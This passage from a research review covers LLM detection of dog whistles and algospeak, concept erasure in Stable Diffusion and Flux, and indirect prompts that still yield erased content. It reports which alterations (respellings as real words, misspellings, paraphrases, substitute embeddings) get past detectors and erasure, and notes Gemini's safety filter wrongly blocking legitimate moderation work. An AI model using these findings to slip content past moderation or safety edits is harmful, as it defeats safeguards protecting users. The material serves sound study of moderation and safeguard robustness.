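For comparison, 62 workers recruited online scored 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3% on the same three questions, even though they could pick terms and definitions from a list. This is a weak benchmark because the workers came from the general public, and members of the in-group, or people who study them, would presumably have done much better. In addition, half the sentences contained a dog whistle, a far higher share than a moderator would see.

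Because these results were disappointing, Kruk and colleagues gave the models an easier task. They supplied a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and asked which sentences used it in the coded sense. They repeated each request and kept only the answers that never changed. GPT-4 reached a precision of 96.2%, meaning that 96.2% of the sentences it labelled as coded really were. This came with lower recall, the share of coded sentences that it found. Gemini did much worse than on the previous test, partly because its own safety system wrongly blocked answers about hateful text, even after the researchers had switched off the adjustable settings for harassment and harm.

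The team then searched Reddit comments and US Congressional records for terms in the glossary and found about 7 million matches. They ran GPT-4 three times over a random 100,000 of these and got a set of 16,550 coded examples. The researchers checked 400 of the examples by hand and found that 85.3% were correct, well below the precision in the earlier test. Some of the errors were coded uses with a different meaning from the one in the glossary, and counting those as correct raises the figure to 89.4%.

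Most of the remaining errors involved sentences whose speakers referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that people in the Muslim world were worried the American campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. GPT-4 labeled "terrorist" in her speech as an Islamophobic dog whistle. A moderator who relied on such labels would sometimes remove posts by people objecting to bigotry.

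The set contains only about one in six of the matches that GPT-4 examined. The true share of coded uses is probably higher, because the method discards doubtful cases. Even so, a word list made from the glossary would block many harmless sentences.

### Finding terms that nobody has listed

Unlike the tests above, which relied on a glossary, Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles itself. It produced 153 of their 340 terms, or 45%. It found 69.4% of those from formal political speech but only 12.9% of those from informal online talk, which platforms most need to find. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised articles exposing particular terms. This could explain the gap, because journalists have had decades to write about politicians' dog whistles and much less time to write about recent forum slang.

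Sasse and colleagues built a benchmark for discovering dog whistles. A system receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in them, and has to find the rest. The researchers used 16,000 Reddit posts, each containing a dog whistle, about 300,000 posts from the far-right platform Gab, and 7 million tweets. Their system, EarShot, converts posts into embeddings and retrieves those closest to posts with a known dog whistle, on the assumption that people use related codes in similar contexts. A language model or a keyword program then picks out suspicious expressions from the retrieved posts.

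| Posts searched | Version of EarShot | Hidden terms found | Suggestions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, a dog whistle in every post | Language model lists the terms | 56.3% | 20.3% |
| Twitter, mostly ordinary posts | Language model lists the terms | 60.3% | 0.9% |
| Twitter, mostly ordinary posts | Classifier screens posts, keyword program picks terms | 1.5% | 10.0% |

On Twitter, a moderator using the version in the middle row would have had to read about 106 suggestions for each correct one. The more cautious version would have wasted less of the moderator's time but found almost nothing. Every system failed on emoji, and they also tended to miss phrases that have common innocent uses, as well as recently coined terms.

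These scores are too low in one respect, because the benchmark counts any suggestion outside its reference list as an error, even if it is a new dog whistle. They may also be too high, because the hidden terms came from a public glossary that the models may have seen in training. EarShot used small open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and a current frontier model would very likely do better.

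Discovery would remain the harder problem with any model. When Kruk's team gave GPT-4 a word and its coded meaning, the model only had to decide which of two senses fitted the sentence. A discovery system has to consider every expression in the collection, and nearly all of them have no coded sense, so even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms. It also has no definition to check against, so it has to judge by who uses the expression and what else they talk about.

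De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *IYKYK* that working out a code is fairly easy once someone has pointed to it. They asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to define terms used on two extremist forums, one for incels (misogynist men who call themselves involuntarily celibate) and the white supremacist site Stormfront. Experts judged the answers. For the incel forum, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the model received no context, and 90.3% when it received full instructions and ten posts containing the term.

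Incel slang is unusually easy to decode because its users build hundreds of words from a few recurring parts. The models did worse on Stormfront. They were also less reliable at identifying which words were in-group terms in the first place, even though a statistical program had already narrowed the choice to 3,050 candidates per forum. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.0% for the incel forum and 64.4% for Stormfront. Showing it example posts mostly made it accept more words, so it found more real in-group terms but also raised more false alarms.

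### Newer models and web search

The models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested later models on Chinese words that have recently taken on an insulting or otherwise harmful sense. One example is "Android", which some users call people they consider low-grade, in contrast to owners of Apple phones. The test had 490 harmful sentences and 134 harmless ones that also contained new expressions.

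Perspective API detected 5.9% of the harmful sentences, and the moderation service of the Chinese search company Baidu detected none. GPT-4o (2024) detected 55.8%, Qwen3-Max detected 85.8%, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash (late 2025) detected 91.8%. Gemini's overall accuracy implies that it flagged only about 4 of the 134 harmless sentences.

Cui and colleagues also sorted the terms by whether an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, already recognized them. Qwen detected 71.3% of the harmful sentences with familiar terms and 52.4% of those with unfamiliar ones. Gemini detected 92.1% and 91.5%, presumably because its training data was recent enough to include both groups. The researchers then trained Qwen to look up suspicious expressions on the web, and it detected 92.9% overall, slightly more than Gemini. When they trained it without the search tool, its detection rate for unfamiliar terms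 was 85.2% instead of 94.1%, while the rate for familiar terms hardly changed.

A platform can keep up with new codes by giving a small model a search engine, at least once someone has explained the code online. The test did not cover codes in their first days of use, because it included a term only if the first page of search results revealed its harmful meaning. Qwen3-Max generated example sentences for the terms, and these may express hostility more plainly than real posts do.

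Real posts seem to be harder for detectors. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested whether models could detect coded language in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while the small Qwen2.5-7B had the best precision. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance, and no model, including GPT-5-mini, led on every measure.

### A formal model of hiding and being understood

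A person writing algospeak has to get past the detector without losing the reader. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express this as an optimisation problem. Let $d$ be the amount of alteration, which in their experiment is roughly the number of altered words in a sentence. Understandability $U(d)$ is the expected share of the audience who can still work out the intended meaning. Detectability $D(d)$ is the probability that the detector flags the message. The sender chooses $d$ to maximise

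$$U(d)\,\bigl(1 - D(d)\bigr).$$

As with the driver's hint, the best choice should lie somewhere in the middle, between no alteration and so much that nobody understands. Fillies and colleagues propose that both quantities fall along an S-shaped curve. For understandability,

$$U(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(d-\beta)}},$$

where $\beta$ is the amount of alteration at which half the audience is lost and $\alpha$ is the steepness of the fall. An audience that shares more background with the sender has a larger $\beta$.

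Their measurements for GPT-4o mini allow a worked example. When code words replaced ordinary words, the fitted curve for understanding had $\alpha = 5.53$ and $\beta = 0.85$. The curve for detection had a steepness of 1.48 and a midpoint of 2.71. With one code word in the sentence,

- $U = 1/(1 + e^{5.53 \times 0.15}) \approx 0.30$,
- $D = 1/(1 + e^{-1.48 \times 1.71}) \approx 0.93$,
- $U(1-D) \approx 0.30 \times 0.07 \approx 0.02$.

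With one code word, about 2 messages in 100 would be both delivered and understood, roughly the same as with the original sentence. A second code word lowers this to fewer than 1 in 1,000 because hardly any reader can follow, so on these figures code words don't help the sender.

If the audience already knows the code, however, $U$ stays close to 1, and the same detection curve gives a success rate of about 61% with three code words. The paper is inconsistent about this curve's midpoint, which is 2.71 in its detailed results for GPT-4o mini but 3.70 in its comparison of all seven models. With the higher midpoint and the same steepness, the success rate with three code words would be about 26%.

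The formula makes two simplifications that favour the sender. It multiplies two averages, which assumes that the messages that fool the detector are no harder to read than the rest. It also includes no penalty for being caught, unlike the model of the driver and the police officer. A creator who could lose an account would choose a safer wording than the one that maximises $U(1-D)$, or would not post at all.

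### Which fails first, the reader or the detector

To test GPT-4o, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of Covid-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, that the model correctly identified as false. GPT-4o then chose the six words that had most influenced its verdict, and a researcher altered them in order of importance to make five versions of each sentence, with about 10% to 50% of the words changed. The researcher did this with each of seven strategies, which produced 700 altered sentences in total. The strategies were respelling a word as a non-word, respelling it as another real word, abbreviation, emoji, paraphrase, code words, and spelling by sound.

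Seven language models then acted as both detectors and readers. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and three small or medium-sized open models. As detectors, the models classified sentences by whether they contained misinformation. As readers, they had to restore the altered words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

Detection fell significantly with more alteration in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and understanding did so in 33. The paper's text gives these totals, but its tallies by strategy add up to 45 and 34. The counts support the claim that both detection and understanding tend to fall, but they don't measure how far. When digits and similar characters turned words into non-words, GPT-4o mini still flagged over 80% of the sentences at the highest level of alteration. The interviewed TikTok creators had reached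 much the same conclusion about digits.

Algospeak can work only if the detector's curve falls to 50% at a lower level of alteration than the reader's. The paper reports these levels but does not systematically compare them. The table lists them for two of the strategies, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Never" means the curve did not fall to 50% within the range tested.

| Model | Code words: detector fails | Code words: reader fails | Respelling as a real word: detector fails | Respelling as a real word: reader fails |
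|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.3 | never |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.7 | never |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.6 | 0.5 | never | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | never |

When code words were used, every model lost the ability to recover the meaning before it stopped flagging the sentences. This holds even if one model interprets the text and another screens it, since the model best at recovering the meaning failed at 1.2 and the weakest detector at 1.7. Respelling a word as another real word worked much better as a way around detection. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok could still restore most of the words after they had stopped flagging most of the sentences, and GPT-4o mini narrowly managed the same. The other three models became unable to recover the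 meaning almost immediately.

Across all seven strategies in this experiment, the detector failed within the tested range and before the reader did in only 7 of the 49 combinations. In those seven, there was a range in which a message was hidden from the detector but still readable. Four of them are in the table, two involve abbreviations, and one involves spelling by sound.

Some of the thresholds look unreliable. Ministral and Qwen, which differ fourfold in size, have the same reading thresholds to four decimal places for five of the seven strategies. Both models may have failed at the reconstruction task in the same way, or the data may contain an error. For spellings that produce non-words, the fitted reading thresholds of GPT-4o and Grok are negative, which would mean that most of the meaning was lost before anyone altered a word.

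The larger problem is that no people took part. A language model processing a code word for the first time resembles an outsider on a forum. Regular members have seen the word many times, so their reading threshold could be far higher. The code-word result therefore applies to senders who want to reach strangers, and it fits the German broadcaster's decision to avoid euphemisms. It is weak evidence about a group that has already agreed on its vocabulary.

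The scoring is also unfair to paraphrases, because a reader can understand a description without guessing the exact word it replaced. For example, someone could recognise the Eiffel Tower from "an iron lattice tower in France" but restore the name as "the tower in Paris". All seven models appeared to stop understanding paraphrases before they stopped detecting them, but they may only have chosen different words. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how well indirect requests work.

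### False positives on in-group speech and dialect

A detector that learns more coded terms may flag more words, including some that the insulted groups use themselves. The glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues includes "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person that antisemites have adopted as a signal to one another. It also includes "baby mama", a term from African American English that others have used as a racist dog whistle. A filter that treated these terms as hateful would block Jewish and Black users who used them without hateful intent.

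Detectors also penalise the way some groups write. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reviews earlier research that found hate speech classifiers associate features of African American English with toxicity. Such classifiers react to certain terms and give too little weight to how people use them. Rebecca Dorn of the University of Southern California found a similar pattern on Twitter, as Cohen reports in *Flagged for Being Queer*. The less represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity, and moderation algorithms often flagged harmless posts by non-binary users.

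Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case, because the same word can be an insult from one person and a friendly greeting from another. One of the interviewed TikTok creators had videos removed for using one. Dorn and her colleagues built a set of non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ+ slurs, labelled by gender-queer annotators, and tested five language models on it. According to Cohen, the models were right less than 24% of the time in some cases.

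Chance and Chang published a broader audit in November 2026, when Perspective API was being phased out and platforms were turning to language models. They tested four general-purpose models and four built for moderation, with Perspective as a baseline. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

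For the three slurs together, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the slur against women and worst on the n-word, where only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt included explicit definitions. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, although its developers designed it to check chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

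The comparison is difficult for the systems because the annotators judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group, while an automated moderator seldom knows who is writing. The general-purpose models were also old by late 2026. But strictness alone does not explain the low agreement. OpenAI's moderation model gave high hate or harassment scores to many reclaimed uses and scores near zero to many derogatory uses of the slur against women. Changing its threshold would have reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

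The same trade-off appeared when Chance and Chang tried to correct ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model that reads its policy from the prompt. They added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, and its F1 score for recognising them rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The probability also fell for derogatory posts, by 0.06, so some abuse became more likely to get through.

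## How image generators are made to suppress a concept

Concept erasure acts on the image generator itself, unlike a text detector. Kim and Qi sort the methods into three families: those that steer the model away from the concept as it runs, those that retrain part of the model, and those that directly calculate new values for a few of its weights.

Developers could instead remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The makers of Stable Diffusion did this with explicit images for version 2.0, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran 4,703 test prompts through both versions. Version 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417. Erasing a concept from an already trained model takes far less computing. Researchers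 developed most of the erasure methods on version 1.4.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has three main parts: a text encoder, a noise predictor and a decoder. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an embedding of 768 numbers. Each embedding also depends on the token's context, so the embedding of "tower" changes if "Eiffel" comes before it.

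The developers trained the noise predictor on captioned pictures to which they had added random noise, so that it learned to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and subtracts a little of the estimate, typically about 50 times. The general layout appears in the early steps and the details in later ones. All this happens on a compressed version of the picture, which the decoder then expands to full size.

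The prompt enters the noise predictor through layers called cross-attention. Let $c$ be the embedding of one token. Two grids of weights, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn it into a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$. Each patch of the unfinished picture supplies a query $q$, and the layer computes

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}(qK^{T})\,V,$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of all the tokens, and $T$ means that $K$ is transposed so that $q$ can be multiplied by each key. Softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A patch where the tower is forming matches the key for "tower" closely, so it receives mostly that token's value.

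A technique called classifier-free guidance then strengthens the prompt's influence. At every step the program makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t)].$$

Here $z_t$ is the unfinished picture at step $t$, $p$ is the embedding of the whole prompt, $\epsilon(z_t, p)$ is the estimate with the prompt, and $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the estimate without it. The guidance scale $\alpha$ is often 7.5, and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the estimate the program uses.

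### Steering away from a concept

The same arithmetic can push a picture away from something. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use a formula with one extra term:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t)] - \beta\,[\epsilon(z_t, s) - \epsilon(z_t)],$$

where $s$ is an embedding that stands for the unwanted concept and $\beta$ is the strength of the push.

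In an invented example, a noise estimate has only two numbers, the first for the Eiffel Tower and the second for a sunset. The estimate is (0.1, 0.1) without a prompt and (0.5, 0.1) with the tower's name alone. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 5 and a prompt names the tower and asks for a sunset, ordinary guidance gives a tower number of $0.1 + 5 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 2.1$. The extra term subtracts $5 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 2.0$, which leaves 0.1.

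| Prompt | Estimate with the prompt | After ordinary guidance | After guidance against the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower by name, at sunset | (0.5, 0.3) | (2.1, 1.1) | (0.1, 1.1) |
| A description of the tower, at sunset | (0.4, 0.3) | (1.6, 1.1) | (−0.4, 1.1) |
| A radio mast at sunset | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.6, 1.1) | (−1.4, 1.1) |

In the top row, the tower number returns to what it would be without a prompt, and the sunset does not change. The formula subtracts the same amount whatever the user wrote, so it also suppresses the description if the description moves the picture in the same direction as the name does. The result is worst for the radio mast, because the push is far stronger than the mast's slight resemblance to the tower warrants.

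Cai and colleagues avoid some of this damage by applying the extra term only when the prompt's embedding is close enough to one that represents the concept. That should spare the mast, but it makes the safeguard depend on wording again, because an unusual enough description might not trigger it.

Negative prompts, which many Stable Diffusion users know as a box for things they don't want to see, are a simpler version. The program replaces $\epsilon(z_t)$ in the ordinary guidance formula with $\epsilon(z_t, s)$, so that the picture moves from the unwanted concept towards the prompt. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, wanted finer control and used

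$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,[\epsilon(z_t, s) - \epsilon(z_t)].$$

The correction $\gamma$ has a separate weight $\mu$ for each number in the estimate. The weight is zero wherever the prompt's estimate exceeds the concept's by at least a threshold $\lambda$, and elsewhere it rises to at most 1. (The paper's formula takes a maximum where the accompanying explanation describes a cap, presumably by mistake.) The method can also delay the correction until after the first steps, to preserve the picture's layout, and carry part of each correction over to later steps.

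As a test, Schramowski and colleagues compiled I2P, now a standard benchmark, from 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. They found the prompts by searching a public gallery for pictures matching 26 keywords and phrases. Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but 39% of the pictures generated from the full set were inappropriate according to two image classifiers. Negative prompts reduced this to 18%. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to 29% at its weakest setting and 9% at its strongest, but its medium setting, at 19%, did no better than negative prompts. Much of the remaining 9% may be false positives, because one of the classifiers flags about that share of harmless pictures.

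Steering leaves the weights as they were, so anyone who downloads the model can remove it as easily as an external filter.

### Retraining the noise predictor

Erased Stable Diffusion, the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, makes the push permanent by training it into the weights. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original predictor, $\epsilon^{*}$, and retrain another copy, $\epsilon_\theta$, to match the target

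$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, s) \leftarrow \epsilon^{*}(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^{*}(z_t, s) - \epsilon^{*}(z_t)],$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. In the example of the tower, with $\eta = 1$, the original predictor answers the tower's name with (0.5, 0.1), and the retrained one learns to answer with (−0.3, 0.1). The name now pushes the picture away from the tower. Training takes 1,000 small updates and needs no collection of pictures, because the model itself generates the half-finished pictures it trains on.

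The effect depends on which weights the developers allow to change. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text comes in, so it mainly affects prompts that contain the erased name. ESD-u changes all the other weights in the predictor, which help to form a car, for example, even when the word "car" is not in the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for an artist's style, to avoid damaging similar styles, and ESD-u for nudity, which the model should avoid even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

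A stronger push removes more of the target concept but also does more damage to unrelated images. With $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered the accuracy of unrelated object pictures by 7%. With $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

The researchers also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used an image classifier to check the results. On average, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, compared with 78.2% before, while its accuracy on the other nine objects fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were the hardest to remove, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures. In some cases the model left out only the crosses and still drew the building.

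### Editing the weights that read the prompt

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new cross-attention weights so that the erased word produces the keys and values of a harmless one. For an artist's name the replacement might be "art", and for nudity it is an empty prompt. The new weights $W$ minimise

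$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2.$$

$W^{\text{old}}$ is the original version of either $W_k$ or $W_v$. $E$ is the set of embeddings to erase, $c_i^{*}$ is the harmless replacement for $c_i$, and $P$ is a set of embeddings to preserve. The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the left-hand sum penalises erased words that miss their replacements, and the right-hand sum penalises changes to the preserved words. This is a least-squares problem, the kind that fits a straight line to data, and it has an exact solution:

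$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W^{\text{old}} c_i^{*} c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The calculation takes under a minute and can erase many concepts at once. With 100 artists erased, the model still followed ordinary prompts nearly as well as before, but with 500, its image quality collapsed.

A simple case shows how such an edit affects words that nobody listed. Suppose the developers erase a single embedding $c$, preserve nothing in particular, and add a penalty $\lambda$ on any change to the weights. For any other embedding $d$, the solution works out as

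$$W d = W^{\text{old}}\left[d + \frac{c \cdot d}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lambda}\,(c^{*} - c)\right],$$

where $c \cdot d$ measures how far the two embeddings overlap. Let every embedding have length 1 and let $\lambda = 0.1$. The erased name itself moves 91% of the way to its replacement. A synonym with an overlap of 0.8 is shifted by 73% of the same amount, and a word from a description with an overlap of 0.2 by only 18%. The edit therefore reaches a rewording only as far as its embedding resembles the name's. Innocent words with a high overlap also shift, which is why UCE has a list of words to preserve.

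Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a model edited with Unified Concept Editing (UCE) could still draw nudity. The word "nudity" produced landscapes, but the researchers could calculate another embedding to which the edited model responded much as the original had responded to the word. This suggests that UCE had redirected the word without removing the model's ability to draw nudity.

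The RECE method also erases that substitute embedding, then calculates the next one and repeats the cycle. The whole process takes about three seconds. Erasing the substitutes without constraint ruined unrelated pictures, so RECE favours substitutes with small values, which alter the weights less. On the I2P prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in pictures from the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

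### Traces in the neighbouring words

The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so erasing one token's embedding can leave information about the concept in the embeddings of other tokens. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-text marker, and the model still drew a puppy.

MACE therefore begins with the surrounding words. To erase "airplane", it takes a prompt containing the word and edits the cross-attention weights so that the other words produce the keys and values they would produce if the prompt said "sky" instead. It then trains a LoRA, a small add-on to the weights, to reduce the attention the word receives where the airplane would appear. This training concentrates on the later steps of image generation. In the early steps, a portrait of Bill Clinton is only a vague face, so interfering then to erase him could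 also spoil portraits of Bill Murray. To erase several concepts, MACE finally merges their LoRAs with a least-squares calculation.

Lu and colleagues compared the methods on ten everyday classes such as aeroplanes, birds and cats. For each class they tested the erased name, three synonyms and the nine other classes. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested object, so lower numbers are better in the middle two columns and higher numbers are better in the last.

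| Method | Erased name | Synonyms | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 84.1% | 67.4% | 98.5% |
| ESD-x | 26.9% | 31.6% | 97.3% |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% |
| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |

Of the two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion, ESD-u did better on synonyms and ESD-x did less damage to other classes, much as expected from their designs. UCE's average covers widely varying results. It almost eliminated cats, but aeroplanes were still recognisable in 40.3% of pictures when the prompt used the name and 49.8% when it used synonyms. Lu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, using each paper's recommended settings.

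### The words that define the concept

To suppress a concept such as nudity or the Eiffel Tower, developers give these methods some words rather than a definition, and the model's own response to those words becomes the target. Safe Latent Diffusion uses a list of 20 terms that runs from "hate" to "cruelty". Erased Stable Diffusion and UCE can work from a single name. MACE used four words for explicit content.

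The choice of words used to define a concept is partly arbitrary. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) trained MACE against unsafe content with two different word lists, MACE's original list and one from a rival method. Two developers who both report erasing unsafe content could therefore have suppressed different things.

Suppressing a concept by its name works best when the concept always looks much the same. Every picture of the Eiffel Tower shows the same building, so suppressing the shapes associated with its name should also block prompts that describe the tower without naming it. Violence is harder to suppress because it has no single appearance. Cai and colleagues found that two existing methods mostly removed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots. Even a plain request for a riot may therefore produce a picture that the developers meant to prevent. To address this, Cai and colleagues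 represent a broad concept with several embeddings, each found by comparing pictures with and without the concept.

### The usual test of success

In a standard evaluation, researchers generate a few hundred pictures with a plain prompt such as "a photo of a [class name]" and count how many still show the erased concept. They then check that unrelated prompts still work, often using captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. This check commonly uses the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of one set of pictures differ from those of another. A lower FID is better.

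Such a test would miss damage to subjects similar to the erased concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most COCO captions have little to do with that concept. If erasing the Eiffel Tower also left a model unable to draw pylons and radio masts, the model could still score well on pictures of kitchens and dogs.

The test also gives little evidence of whether erasure withstands rewording. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that early evaluations often relied on a small number of direct prompts. The MACE experiment goes further by testing synonyms, but these still name the object. *Receler* (2023) tested paraphrased prompts that no longer named the target. Erased Stable Diffusion and UCE still produced pictures much like the original model's. *EMMA* (2025), a broader benchmark, found that none of five recent methods fully eliminated a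 concept.

I2P is a partial exception, since few of its prompts contain obviously offensive words. But the people who wrote those prompts were writing for an ordinary model and had no reason to work around an erased one. The counts are also hard to compare between papers. Lu and colleagues found 743 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and Gong and colleagues found 646, although both used the same model, prompts, detector and detection threshold. A method's score is therefore best compared with those of other methods in the same paper.

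### Newer image models

Unlike version 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, both from 2024, are rectified-flow transformers. They are trained on straight paths from noise to picture, and they predict a velocity, the direction to move along the path, instead of the noise. Text and picture tokens also pass through shared attention layers, and a large text encoder, T5, supplies much of the information about the prompt.

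Guidance and retraining need only a change of symbol. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, keep the training target of Erased Stable Diffusion and put velocity in place of noise:

$$v_\theta(z_t, s) \leftarrow v^{*}(z_t) - \eta\,[v^{*}(z_t, s) - v^{*}(z_t)].$$

They report that this alone often leaves traces of the concept, so they add a penalty on the attention that the target word receives.

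Editing cross-attention weights seems harder because Flux has no separate cross-attention layers. Fan and colleagues conclude that the older methods cannot be transferred directly, but other researchers have adapted them by editing different layers. *Mosaic* (2026) applies MACE's merging calculation to the ordinary weight matrices of a newer transformer, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) tests UCE on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.

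On Flux, UCE worked for objects. After the edit, 87.5% of the pictures requested by an object's name no longer showed it, although the model also became worse at drawing other objects. For artistic styles, the figure was 67.4%, which probably isn't evidence that the edit worked. The classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of pictures from the unedited Flux, so a model with nothing erased would have scored about 68%.

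On the I2P prompts, a nudity detector's count fell from 605 to 173 with UCE and to 199 with EraseAnything, the predecessor of Fan's method. UCE's 71% reduction matches what Gong and colleagues measured on version 1.4. UCE also worsened picture quality, raising the FID from 21.3 to 30.7, while EraseAnything raised it to 21.8. Kumar and colleagues' own method, which replaces the layer that carries the text into the picture-making part, reduced the count to 153 with an FID of 22.8.

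The change of text encoder may also affect which rewordings an edit covers. Fan and colleagues looked up the words whose T5 embeddings were closest to that of "nude" and got "lean", "deer" and "girl", whereas a chatbot suggested "naked" and "unclothed". If an edit spreads to words with overlapping embeddings, on T5 it could miss real synonyms and disturb unrelated words. This is a guess, because T5 represents whole sentences better than single words and the researchers looked up only one word.

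They also tried the most literal form of suppression, which is to find the target word's position in the prompt and set the attention it receives to zero. This worked on plain prompts, but a small misspelling brought the concept back. In training their own method, they shuffle the word order so that the model cannot tie the suppression to a fixed position.

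## Ordinary-language requests tested on image generators

Researchers who erase a concept from an image generator usually test the result by asking for the concept by name, but a person who wants a forbidden picture may describe the concept without naming it. An indirect request works only if the generator connects the description to the concept. Several experiments have measured how often unedited models do this.

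### Requests that leave out the name

Yang and colleagues, who supplied the Eiffel Tower example, built the benchmark ImplicitBench from more than 2,000 indirect requests. They gave the requests to six image generators, the newest being DALL-E 3 from 2023, and made four pictures for each. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of over 200 symbols (such as landmarks, foods, clothes and company logos) and about 300 celebrities. The requests for restricted content came from a public gallery of users' prompts.

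| Model | Symbols of all kinds | Logos | Politicians | Actors | Singers | Restricted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 81.6% | 36.0% | 61% | 71% | 50% | 33.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83.3% | 48.1% | 76% | 57% | 36% | 30.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 83.5% | 40.7% | 78% | 64% | 72% | 30.5% |
| Midjourney | 84.9% | 55.6% | 72% | 80% | 54% | 27.4% |
| DALL-E 2 | 83.7% | 35.8% | 45% | 33% | 18% | 13.3% |
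| DALL-E 3 | 89.0% | 61.1% | 51% | 42% | 18% | 17.8% |

The symbol scores measure how well the models interpreted descriptions more than how well the descriptions evaded filters, since no company was trying to block pictures of sushi or Panama hats. The models of the time could usually interpret the descriptions correctly, except for descriptions of logos. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the variety and abstractness of logos.

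For the celebrities, a face-recognition program compared each picture with five photographs of the person. The two DALL-E models produced recognisable actors and singers much less often than most of the others, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's stricter privacy policies. In all the models, more famous people appeared more often. Many of the descriptions identify the person by their best-known songs, films or books more than by appearance. A word list that included those titles would catch some of these descriptions.

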